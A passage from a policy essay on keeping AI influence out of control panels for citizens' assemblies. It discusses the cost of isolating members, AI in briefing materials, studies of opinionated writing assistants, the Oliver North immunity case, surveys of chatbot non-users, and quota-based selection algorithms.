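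In a locked-down venue, staff collect phones at the door and provide computers that open only approved pages. Two supervisors at $200 a day each would add about $33 per member per day to the cost of a panel of 12. The venue works best for a panel that lasts one day, because members never go home with the question unsettled. If the panel meets over several weekends, the venue stops members from consulting a chatbot during an argument but not that evening, when they may be keenest to find out who was right. Organisers still have to rely on the promise for those evenings.

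A residential panel keeps members from consulting AI at home in the evenings. If rooms, meals and night staff add $300 per person a day, a five-day stay for a panel of 12 would cost an extra $18,000. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point effect took about 68 panels in each condition. The organisers would have to isolate the assisted panels too, because otherwise they could not tell whether a difference came from the adviser or from five days in a hotel. Isolating all 136 panels would cost about $2.4 million, not far short of the bill for the Simpson jury.

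To check compliance, staff can collect phones, watches and tablets on arrival, provide a shared telephone for family calls, and log its use. They would rely partly on members' honesty about a second phone, since few people would tolerate the searches used at the Vatican. Someone would also have to decide which news members may see. The traditional solution is to cut the relevant pages out of a newspaper, but whoever chooses the pages has some influence over the panel. A short panel could go without news.

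Even then, members arrive with opinions they may have formed with a chatbot's help, and can pass them on to each other. A washout of 98 days, the length calculated earlier, would weaken those opinions if they fade at all. Compliance would be difficult because members would spend those days at home, at work and among people who use AI. For three months, even the most expensive level of isolation would depend on the same promise to avoid AI as the cheapest. Software that blocks chatbots on members' devices would help with direct use, but could do little about indirect influence through newspapers. Housing one panel of 12 for the whole washout would cost about $350,000, roughly the estimate for the Anthony jury. Many people would refuse to go without AI for so long even at home, and those who agreed might not resemble the public.

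### What isolation does to deliberation

Isolation also affects the panel members, so an organiser who removed every trace of AI might end up studying the effects of confinement. Members may become stressed, hurry to finish, or lose touch with the people they are supposed to represent.

Evidence on stress comes mainly from the National Center for State Courts' manual *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998), which drew on more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people called for jury duty but not chosen. About a third of those who reported for duty felt some stress. The share was 86 per cent among 37 jurors in death penalty cases and 25 per cent among 432 people who never sat on a jury. The manual lists sequestration among the extra strains of notorious trials. Those trials also tend to be long and to involve disturbing evidence, so the figures can't show how much of the stress comes from isolation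 itself. People told the researchers that they disliked not knowing what would happen next and waiting without explanation. Organisers can reduce both, and a panel considering a bypass would not have to see disturbing evidence.

Isolating a panel may push it to decide in haste. The papal conclave began partly as a way to hurry the cardinals. After an election that lasted almost three years, Pope Gregory X ruled in 1274 that the electors should be shut in together, with their meals cut to a single dish after three days and to bread, water and wine five days after that. Legal writers have long suspected that sequestered jurors, too, give in to the majority in order to go home, since they can leave as soon as they agree. Organisers of a panel can remove this incentive by fixing the closing date in advance, so that nobody gets home earlier by conceding, though members might still get bored and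 stop listening.

Fixed dates don't help people who can't stay at a panel at all. When New York judges began letting juries go home, people who could not be sequestered for family or religious reasons became able to serve, and Lippman concluded that this made juries more representative. A residential panel would lose the same kinds of people, including many single parents and people caring for a relative. Quotas for age and sex would not reveal the loss, because organisers could fill each place with someone of the same age and sex who has no such duties. Paying for childcare and replacement carers would let some of the excluded people take part.

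Losing contact with constituents matters more for a panel than for a jury. The Ninth Circuit instruction forbids jurors to discuss the case even with their families, but a member of a citizens' assembly may learn something by asking a neighbour who is a nurse how a proposed law would change work on the ward. Members of the Irish assembly also had time between weekends to think about a question before returning to it. If organisers let members telephone their neighbours about the topic, some of the neighbours will have asked a chatbot, and its arguments will reach the panel through them. Organisers could instead invite nurses and other affected people to speak to the panel in person. This would keep some of the contact, but the organisers would decide whom the members hear from.

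If the organisers isolate both panels in the same way, stress, haste and the absence of carers affect both, and much of their effect cancels out in the comparison. But isolation can still distort the result if it changes how people respond to the adviser. Members who can't telephone a friend or check a claim online may rely on the adviser more, so the experiment could overstate how far the same adviser would steer an assembly that goes home at night. A government that only wants to know what an adviser adds when members live as usual, with access to chatbots, has no reason to isolate anyone.

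Organisers who can afford it could add a third set of panels that work without AI and whose members go home each evening after promising not to use it there. If these panels reached similar conclusions to the isolated AI-free ones, the organisers could run later panels without the hotel. If the conclusions differed, the cause might be either confinement or AI influence from outside, and the organisers could start by checking members' chat histories.

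## Briefing papers, experts and staff who use AI

Isolation can't keep AI out of a panel if the organisers' own staff and experts use it to prepare what members read and hear.

### Where AI enters an assembly

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* collects 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types, from drafting text to facilitating live discussions. In one case, the council in Swindon, England, built a tool called Simply Readable. It uses generative AI to turn technical documents into Easy Read, a simplified format that helps people with learning disabilities. The OECD found its cases through desk research, so they can't show how common each use is.

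*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, reports that organisers are trying AI for transcription, translation, summaries and learning materials. The table lists tasks that these two publications describe, in order from the start of an assembly to the end.

| Stage | What AI can do | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
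| Framing the question | Group public submissions into themes | Which issues the panel considers |
| Writing the briefing | Search for studies, draft text, simplify it, translate it | Which evidence members see, and in what words |
| Hearing experts | Filter and rank members' questions | What the experts talk about |
| Small-group discussion | Transcribe, prompt or moderate | Who speaks, and which objections come up again |
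| Final report | Summarise transcripts, draft text | What members think they agreed |

Chwalisz and colleagues judge each use of AI by whether it leaves members better at deliberating. By that standard, transcription and translation do almost no harm, a first summary that the group then revises may do more good than harm, and having a model do all the interpretation defeats the purpose. Organisers of an AI-free panel need a different standard, because a tool can leave members' skills intact and still change their conclusions. For example, Chwalisz and colleagues approve of AI that filters members' questions for the experts, which could do a lot of damage on an AI-free panel. If the software ranks a question about wrongful arrests so low that time runs out before anyone asks it, members never hear the answer.

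Some uses of AI are easy to recognise as assistance. At assemblies in Japan, members have listened to an expert and then answered prompts from a tool called Cartographer about what they think and don't yet understand. Members at each table review the results on a shared screen before they start talking. Organisers might overlook software that works in the background. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes BCause, a platform where a language model picks out the issues, positions and arguments in a meeting transcript, and a human curator reviews and edits them. The curator can easily move an argument the model misplaced, but would have to reread the transcript to notice one the model had missed. Practitioners have told Chwalisz and colleagues that presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and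 their own work.

AI use in the literature search is even easier to overlook, because none of the AI's words need to appear in the briefing. The audit *Synthetic Sources?*, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16 per cent of the sources they cited were AI-generated. If each source independently carried that risk, a drafter who took 20 sources from such a tool would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one AI-generated source. The true chance is probably lower, because AI-generated sources tend to cluster on the same websites.

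### What a writing assistant does to the writer

A chatbot that only finishes a civil servant's sentences may still influence the argument, even if the civil servant feels it is their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

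In 2026 a team including Mor Naaman of Cornell University published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some with a biased AI assistant, then rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side. This was also true of people who had accepted none of its suggestions, so organisers can't remove the influence by deleting the AI's sentences from a draft.

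About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. Suggestions that appeared as people typed influenced them more than similar suggestions shown as fixed text, according to the abstract that beSpacific reproduces. A drafter who reads an AI summary may therefore be affected less than one who writes with autocomplete.

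In both studies the researchers told the assistant which side to take, whereas a council's drafting software has no instruction to oppose facial recognition. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even a neutral assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. Those choices may have little effect, since models that talked naturally did not detectably change people's views in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues. But a small shift in one drafter's views can reach hundreds of panel members, so organisers have more reason to worry about a drafter's AI use than about one member's.

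### The prosecution of Oliver North

American courts have considered a case in which the people in charge shielded themselves from an outside influence but the people they relied on did not. In November 1986 a Lebanese newspaper reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Officials had diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Congress wanted to question Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, who had worked on the staff of the National Security Council. North invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so Congress granted him "use immunity" and compelled him to testify.

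This kind of immunity bars prosecutors from using a person's answers, or anything the answers lead to, against that person. The Supreme Court had approved it in Kastigar v. United States (1972), on the condition that if the government later prosecutes the person, it must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony" (quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity*).

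North testified live on national television for six days in July 1987. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel prosecuting the case, had warned Congress of the danger. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* describes how Walsh's staff avoided the testimony and "canned" what witnesses had already told them, putting it on record before North spoke. A dissenting judge later pointed out that FBI agents had interviewed more than eighty important figures in the affair before North testified.

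At the 1989 trial, Judge Gesell excused every prospective juror who recalled North's testimony at all. He told witnesses to speak only from personal knowledge and dismissed one who said he couldn't. The jury found North guilty on three of twelve counts, according to the Office of Independent Counsel.

In July 1990, in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North*, the D.C. Circuit set aside all three of North's convictions by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the prosecutors had protected themselves well from North's testimony to Congress, but many witnesses were "thoroughly soaked" in it. Officials from the Justice Department, the CIA, the White House and the State Department had studied and summarised it to prepare themselves or their superiors for questioning. Robert McFarlane, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, testified to Congress before North did,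 then asked to return afterwards, when he revised his account and recalled things he had not remembered before. He later became a key prosecution witness.

The majority ruled that witnesses who refresh their memories with such testimony are using it, even if everything they then say is true. Gesell's warnings were not enough because they did not ensure that witnesses could separate what they already knew from what they had heard. The prosecution would have to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. It could do this by showing that a witness had never been exposed to the testimony, or that prosecutors had recorded and sealed the evidence before the witness was exposed. At a new hearing in 1991, McFarlane said that North's testimony had "colored" his own, and Walsh agreed to drop the case.

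Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented. She found it striking that North's lawyers could not point to a single instance of tainted testimony, and thought the ruling made it almost impossible to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. A later case showed how a witness could exploit the ruling. At a hearing before the trial of John Poindexter, North's former superior, North claimed that he couldn't separate his own memories from what Poindexter had told Congress. The judge thought North was lying and let him testify at the trial, but the appeals court overturned Poindexter's convictions. A dissenting judge in that case complained that defendants now needed only "a well timed case of amnesia" from a witness.

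### Who should have to prove it

Organisers who avoid AI themselves but hire experts who use it are in the same position as Walsh's team. Asking an expert to leave out anything that came from a chatbot is much like Gesell's instruction, since both rely on people remembering where they learned something, which they do unreliably.

The burden of proof should fall on the organisers too. Critics who had to show that AI shaped a particular sentence in a briefing would nearly always fail, because only the drafter might know where the sentence came from. The organisers choose the drafters and can require them to keep records. If the organisers can't show that the materials are independent, they should say so, and they should not treat agreement between the two panels as evidence that the adviser is harmless.

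It would be a mistake to apply the rule as strictly to panels. The court was protecting a constitutional right, and accepted that a guilty person might go free as a result. An AI-free panel is a way of measuring something, and can still be useful when slightly contaminated. Organisers could copy two allowances the court made. The prosecution had to show independence only on the balance of probabilities, and a conviction could survive a clearly harmless lapse. An organiser could ask whether each argument in the briefing more likely than not came from a source without AI and, if not, whether the panel would miss the argument if it were cut.

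Judges in the North case at least had a transcript of everything North said, and could compare it with what witnesses said later. An expert's conversations with a chatbot leave no such record unless the expert saves them.

### A protocol for the materials

Organisers can start by having everyone who prepares materials sign a declaration of AI use. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) contains a good model. It states that the researchers used AI to find and summarise earlier work, polish their own drafts and help with analysis code, but not to produce ideas, arguments or research questions. This is more useful than a box marked "AI used" because readers can see that the search may have affected which studies the researchers knew about. But people forget or conceal their use, as the students did in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, and those who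 believe the AI was neutral won't think it worth mentioning that it changed their minds.

Using old sources can reduce AI influence where the subject allows. A briefing on the ethics of abortion could rely almost entirely on work published before 2022, which ChatGPT can't have shaped. Such sources would be inadequate for a briefing on live facial recognition, because the law and the accuracy of the cameras have probably changed since then. Organisers should use print or archived copies, because websites revise old pages. Even then, AI influences the choice of evidence if a drafter asks a chatbot which old articles to read.

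Two teams could also write separate briefings without contact, and a third person could list every argument that appears in only one of them. If 136 panels take part, half with an adviser and half without, organisers could give each briefing to half the panels in each condition. They could then measure the effect of the briefing as precisely as the effect of the adviser, without recruiting anyone else. But both teams may have absorbed the same arguments from AI before they started, and organisers could then be wrongly reassured when the briefings agree.

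Live cross-examination would test experts without notes or devices, with questions from members and an opposing expert. An expert who is repeating a chatbot's claim may struggle to say where it comes from. But a good expert can learn an AI-drafted argument well enough to defend it, and members can't ask about a consideration that nobody has mentioned. The opposing expert is more likely to notice the omission, unless both experts prepared with the same chatbot.

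Finally, organisers can keep an audit trail of who found each claim, in what source and with what tool, along with earlier drafts and any chat logs. They could adapt canning by asking experts to write down their opinions, with reasons, before they start preparing for the panel. Naaman does something similar, using AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Tracing every claim in a briefing with 300 claims would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. The trail can't include a conversation on someone's own phone, and an expert who has used chatbots for years will write an opinion already influenced by them.

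### What a ban would cost

Reading public submissions is probably the largest job to do without AI. The Irish assembly received about 13,000 on abortion alone, and at three minutes each, they would take one person 650 hours, or about 17 working weeks. A random sample of 1,000 would take 50 hours and would almost certainly include any argument that appears in 1 per cent of submissions. An argument that appears in only one submission in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. AI could process all 13,000, but a summary that sorted them into ten themes might well drop an argument that rare.

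Banning AI can also exclude people. If the council has no money for human translators or Easy Read writers, some members won't be able to follow the briefing. Organisers could let AI convert the text and have a person compare the result with the original, which is easier than checking a summary because every sentence should have a counterpart. They could also let AI produce transcripts and have a person check them against the recording. The rule would then ban AI from choosing what members hear but allow it to reproduce words that a person has already chosen. Translation doesn't fit this rule neatly, because it involves choosing between words such as "surveillance" and "monitoring", which may both be accurate but leave different impressions.

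Both panels should get the same briefing, written without AI, even if AI would have improved it. If only the AI-free panel got the unaided version, the gap between the panels would include the difference in briefing quality, and nobody could tell how much of it came from steering. Using the same briefing still isn't perfectly fair, because the AI adviser can fill gaps in a poor briefing for one panel but not the other, and the benefit would look like the adviser's influence.

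To find out how serious those gaps are before the panels meet, organisers could also commission an AI-assisted briefing. Specialists would mark errors and omissions in both briefings without knowing which is which. If they agree that the unaided briefing leaves out something important, its drafters can research the point themselves and add it. The audit trail should then record that the idea to include it came partly from AI.

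## Who does not use AI, and why

Isolation and carefully prepared briefing papers can't undo the influence of AI that members used before they joined a panel. Organisers might therefore look for people who say they never use AI chatbots. There are still many of them, but they are not representative of the public.

### Non-users in the United States

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 51 per cent of American adults were non-users. The figures by age and race come from *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and those by gender, income and party come from the full report by Gottfried and colleagues.

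| Group | Never use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 34% |
| Aged 30–49 | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 58% |
| Aged 65 and over | 77% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 29% |
| Hispanic | 50% |
| Black | 51% |
| White | 54% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 53% |
| Lower income | 59% |
| Middle income | 51% |
| Upper income | 34% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 51% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 50% |

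Age makes the largest difference. If organisers drew 99 non-users at random, about 34 would be 65 or over and 13 would be under 30. A panel matching the adult population would have about 23 people aged 65 or over and 20 under 30. Men and women differ little in whether they ever use a chatbot, but 27 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women use one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026).

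Pew did not publish figures by education, but NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In November 2025, half of Americans with a high school education or less never used AI for personal activities, compared with 40 per cent of those with some college and 22 per cent of those with a degree.

Pew also asked non-users about five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54 per cent named concern about their personal information, and 45 per cent did not trust chatbots to be accurate. Twenty-nine per cent didn't know how to use them, and 3 per cent feared other people's judgement. These total 191 per cent, so the average non-user gave nearly two major reasons. None of the five was a moral objection, such as harm to artists or the environment, so the survey didn't measure how many people refuse AI on principle.

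Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40 per cent who said they were not at all likely to. Five per cent said they were very or extremely likely to, 16 per cent said somewhat likely and 12 per cent were unsure.

### South Korea and Italy

South Koreans' reasons for not using generative AI vary with age. In a 2025 government survey of 50,750 people aged three and over, 55.5 per cent had not used it. Among non-users aged 12 to 19, 68 per cent said they had no interest or need, while about a quarter of non-users in their sixties and older said they did not know how to use it. Lee (2026) reports these figures in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, a blog essay asking whether non-users have refused AI or been left behind.

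Another Korean survey covered 4,324 adults who used the internet daily on their phones, and 61 per cent of them had not used generative AI. Of these non-users, 64 per cent said it was hard to use or learn, and 59 per cent found the cost a burden, a reason that Pew did not offer.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 adults in Italy, of whom 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. Forty per cent of these non-users cited a lack of competence as an obstacle. Women made up 64 per cent of the non-users and 46 per cent of the users. The researchers recruited through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and 69 per cent of their sample had degrees, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how many Italians avoid AI, but it is more useful for comparing non-users with users.

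### Why the estimates disagree

In May 2026, Elon University's *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49 per cent ever used a chatbot. The table also includes polls by YouGov (2026) and Ipsos (2026), and an earlier one from Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also commissioned the Ipsos poll.

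| Poll | Dates | What people had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | 7–9 November 2025 | Used AI for personal activities, even occasionally | 62% |
| Epoch AI | 25 November – 3 December 2025 | Used an AI service in the past week | 60%, unweighted |
| YouGov | 13–16 February 2026 | Used AI at all | 63% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| Ipsos | 3–6 March 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
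| Rainie and Anderson | 14–18 May 2026 | Used a language model in the past week | 65% |

The period each survey asked about can't explain the 16-point gap between Elon and Pew, because fewer people should have used a chatbot in a particular week than ever use one. Growth in chatbot use between February and May probably explains about 3 of those points, judging by how fast Pew's figure had been rising.

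The YouGov and NORC results depend more on how respondents define the term, because the questions were about "AI" rather than chatbots. Someone who dictates to a voice assistant or translates a menu may count that as AI. YouGov's 63 per cent can also include a person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, and only 23 per cent said they used AI regularly.

The choice of panel also affects the measured rate of AI use. Epoch AI's first survey was conducted online and weighted to represent registered voters, and 3,382 of its 5,660 participants (60 per cent) had used an AI service in the past week. Three months later, the figure was 50 per cent on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, which recruits members by randomly selecting postal addresses. Use is unlikely to have fallen by ten points over one winter, so the first survey probably attracted more AI users. Prolific is the extreme case, with only 63 of 960 participants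 in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reporting that they used no generative AI tool.

Elon's figures are higher than Ipsos's for nearly every product, notably Google's Gemini. Elon found that 38 per cent of adults had used it in the past week, against 21 per cent in the Ipsos poll, while Pew found that 24 per cent ever used it. Some of Elon's respondents may have counted reading one of Google's AI search summaries as using Gemini, but neither pollster checked what people meant.

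SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) seems to confirm the 65 per cent, but it covers the same five days in May. The two reports may well draw on the same interviews, since SSRS ran Elon's 2025 survey, according to the methodology in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025).

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) notes that its October 2026 poll changed "past week" to "past 7 days" in the question, and cautions that such changes may affect the answers. Organisers looking for non-users should ask more than one question, because a person who says no to "Do you use AI chatbots?" may say yes when shown a list of products and features.

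### Four kinds of non-user

Some people refuse AI on principle. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) counted the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for avoiding AI tools. Twenty-five were about the environment, 24 were about the practices of AI companies, such as how they train their models, and 13 were about a general mistrust of AI. Teenagers who reject AI complain that it devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is fake, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Fortune (2026).

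Many people may not use AI even where almost everyone has access to it. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28 per cent of students at the Minnesota college had not used a generative AI tool that school year. This was true of almost half of students in the humanities and about a fifth in natural sciences and mathematics. The figures don't show how many of these students objected to AI and how many had no use for it.

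People who refuse to use AI would be the easiest panel members to trust to keep a promise not to use it. But they would bring strong convictions about technology companies and often about the environment, which could affect their views on facial recognition or a new bypass. If a panel of refusers opposed the bypass and a panel of ordinary citizens with an AI adviser supported it, the difference might have had nothing to do with the adviser.

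Other people see no use for a chatbot. They may be retired, or content with a search engine and a telephone. Lee points out that "not interested" covers people who have considered AI and decided against it as well as people who have never looked into it. Both groups probably resemble other people of their age and education more closely than refusers do, although nobody has tested this.

Some people do not use AI because they lack skill, confidence or money, not because they object to it. *Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026) sorted French university teachers into three profiles. About 36 per cent used generative AI at work, and 41 per cent did not use it because they lacked time, training or knowledge of the tools. The remaining 23 per cent or so chose not to use it because they saw no benefit, objected on ethical or ideological grounds, or doubted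 its reliability. Even in this highly educated group, practical obstacles were more common than deliberate avoidance.

Panel members who struggle with technology may also struggle with long briefing papers, especially if the organisers have ruled out AI tools that simplify text. A panel with many such members might discuss the evidence less thoroughly than an AI-assisted panel, and organisers could credit the AI adviser with an improvement that came partly from differences in membership.

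Finally, some people use AI without knowing it. They may dictate messages to a phone, accept its suggested replies or read AI search summaries. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 24 per cent have a smart speaker, about the same share as use a chatbot. Unknowing users would probably be the most ordinary members of a non-user panel, and the ones its organisers would be most likely to record wrongly as having had no direct use of AI.

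Pew's survey can't show how large each group is, since people gave several reasons at once. The same person may distrust chatbots, dislike the companies and not know how to open an account.

### Whether non-users think differently

Non-users trust AI less than users do and are more pessimistic about its effect on society. In NORC's November survey, 20 per cent of people who never used AI in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 80 per cent of daily users. Sixty-five per cent of never-users expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years, compared with 31 per cent of daily users.

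NORC did not hold age or education constant, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how much each could matter. Trust was 41 per cent among people with a high school education or less and 61 per cent among graduates. So even if everyone who never uses AI were in the less educated group and every daily user had a degree, education would account for only about 20 points of the 60-point gap in trust between them. Age would not explain much either, because the least trusting group was people aged 30 to 44, who use AI more than people over 60 do. The rest of the gap could exist because distrust keeps people away from AI, or because using it builds trust. NORC favours the idea that each reinforces the other, but its survey can't test that because it questions different people each time.

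No survey here found that heavy use of AI by young adults goes with optimism about it. In the Pew survey, 66 per cent of people under 30 used chatbots, the highest share of any age group, yet 48 per cent expected AI to harm society, compared with 35 per cent of people aged 65 and over. In NORC's survey, 52 per cent of young adults expected harm, compared with 54 per cent of all adults. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports an August 2026 survey, found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI.

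If Pew's age pattern is right, non-users are older than users, and older people are less pessimistic. Comparing people of the same age would then probably widen the difference in pessimism between users and non-users. An organiser who recruited only non-users would also lose many of the young people who know AI well and fear its effects.

In a Pew survey, more than half of non-users said they avoid chatbots largely out of concern for their personal information. That concern could directly affect a panel on police facial recognition, but many chatbot users share it. In the same survey, 71 per cent of all adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user thought so, at least two-fifths of chatbot users must have too.

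For most other attitudes, the evidence is thin or missing:

- **Politics.** Republicans and Democrats use chatbots equally, but their views of AI have changed places. Rutgers found that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, and 44 and 56 per cent in August 2026. Nobody seems to have compared the views of users and non-users on issues such as taxes or abortion while holding age and education constant.
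- **News habits.** Thirteen per cent of American adults get news from chatbots. None of these surveys compares what users and non-users otherwise read and watch.
- **Religion.** None of them reports whether religious people use AI less.
- **Knowledge of AI.** Thirteen per cent of Americans, and 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over, had heard nothing at all about chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues linked non-use to age, less education and less familiarity with older language tools such as machine translation. That analysis concerns who adopts chatbots, not what non-users believe.

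Pew could fill several of these gaps cheaply by adding a few policy questions to its survey. Its February sample contained 2,502 non-users and 2,605 users, and it already knows their party, education and religious affiliation because it uses them to weight its results. The answers would show whether non-users and users of the same age, schooling and faith tend to disagree about anything besides AI, and therefore how far organisers could correct a non-user panel by reweighting.

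### A shrinking group

In August 2024, 66 per cent of American adults had never used a chatbot or had never heard of one. By February 2026, 51 per cent were non-users. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", so people who had tried a chatbot and given up could now answer no. The share who had never tried one therefore probably fell by more than the drop from 66 to 51 per cent. Women accounted for much of the change. Their use rose from 28 to 47 per cent, while men's rose from 39 to 50 per cent.

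The share of people who don't use AI may not be falling steadily. In NORC's surveys, the share who never used AI personally fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 42 per cent in August and 38 per cent in November, but the second drop was small enough to be due to chance. Despite its title, Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* found that frequent use among people familiar with AI tools had not changed since November 2025.

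Pew's data suggest that if the share of non-users kept falling at the same pace, about 40 per cent of American adults would be non-users in February 2027. The figure would also be about 40 per cent if everyone who said they were at least somewhat likely to start using AI did so, and nobody else did. People often misjudge what they will do, and an employer or a bank can make the decision for them by replacing its staff with a chatbot.

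The 40 per cent of non-users who said they were not at all likely to start make up about a fifth of all adults. In South Korea, Lee reports, 73 per cent of the 8,002 people surveyed in both 2024 and 2025 had not used generative AI in either year. Nearly four-fifths of them said in both years that they knew little or nothing about AI. As people who are merely uninterested try chatbots, those who refuse to use them or have barely heard of them may make up a growing share of non-users. The Conversation (2025) compared people who abstain on principle to vegans, who are at most about 4 per cent of Americans but have persisted for decades. If people who refuse AI or know little about it came to make up most non-users, panels of non-users recruited several years apart could reach different conclusions because their members differed, even if AI had changed nobody's mind.

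## Choosing panel members by how much they use AI

A panel of only non-users would be older than the public and trust AI less. Organisers can try to correct this by setting quotas when they choose members, or afterwards by giving some members' answers more weight.

### How a civic lottery works

Organisers rarely hand-pick members, because people would suspect them of fixing the result. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) describes how an employee recruiting for the Irish Citizens' Assembly found seven members among his own contacts, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased. A lottery avoids this suspicion. Organisers can't compel people to serve, so they send thousands of invitations at random and choose the panel from those who volunteer. Typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people are willing, according to *Neutralizing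 Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). Graduates tend to accept more often, so a simple draw among the volunteers would produce too many of them. Organisers use quotas to prevent such imbalances. For example, they might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

Quotas also make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. If organisers want one chatbot user and one non-user, and three of the four volunteers are users, the non-user is certain of a seat and each user has a one-in-three chance.

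Real panels may have hundreds of volunteers and quotas in eight categories. Older selection programs added one member at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues showed in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021) that a widely used program of this kind gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. The people with the lowest chances had many characteristics that were common among the volunteers.

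Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead assigns probabilities to whole panels. It starts with a few panels that meet every quota and sets their probabilities to make the lowest chance of a seat among the volunteers as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It then looks for another panel that would make the chances more equal, and repeats the process until none exists. Finally, it draws one panel using the probabilities.

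In the largest of the ten real cases the researchers examined, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of being selected was 6.4 per cent. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent.

### Adding AI use to the quotas

An organiser could treat AI use as one more quota category. About half of American adults don't use AI, so a panel of 99 would need about 50 non-users. If both panels had this quota, they would start with the same mix of users and non-users. Random assignment makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it. Recruiting only users or only non-users would be easy, since both groups are large.

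The difficulty comes from combining AI use with other characteristics. Four age bands, two sexes, two levels of education and four regions make 64 combinations, and adding AI use doubles that to 128, more than the panel has seats. Quotas usually apply to each category separately, so a panel need not include every combination, but organisers have less choice when many combinations have no candidates.

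A pool of volunteers may include very few young graduates who never use AI. If 10,000 invitations produced 400 volunteers who mirrored the American public, about 80 would be under 30. If 30 per cent of those had degrees, there would be 24 young graduates. In the Pew survey, 34 per cent of people under 30 never use a chatbot, and NORC found that graduates were a little over half as likely as the average adult to avoid AI. If that ratio holds among the young, about 20 per cent of young graduates are non-users, or about five of the 24. Divided by two sexes and four regions, those five would probably leave at least half of the eight combinations empty.

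This matters most for a panel of non-users only. To match the public's age profile, an organiser would need to fill 20 seats from 27 non-users under 30, and 23 seats from 71 non-users aged 65 and over. A young non-user would then have a 74 per cent chance of a seat and an older one a 32 per cent chance. No algorithm could make these chances more equal, because the age quotas fix the number of seats for each group. If the organiser also required six of the young members to have degrees, the panel could not be filled, since only about five young non-users with degrees volunteered.

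The organiser could double the number of invitations or loosen a quota. One of the ten cases that Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues examined had exact targets in only four categories. Even with 825 volunteers for 75 seats, no panel could meet them all, so the researchers relaxed the target that the organisers had ranked lowest. Anyone adding a quota for AI use should likewise decide in advance which quota to loosen.

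Volunteers also report their own characteristics, and some may lie to get a seat. If one of the three chatbot users in the panel of two claimed to be a non-user, that person's chance would rise from a third to a half, and the panel might end up with two users. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that under LEXIMIN a volunteer who guesses which characteristics are scarce can sometimes become certain of selection. They propose an alternative, Goldilocks, which avoids very high chances as well as very low ones by minimising

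highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

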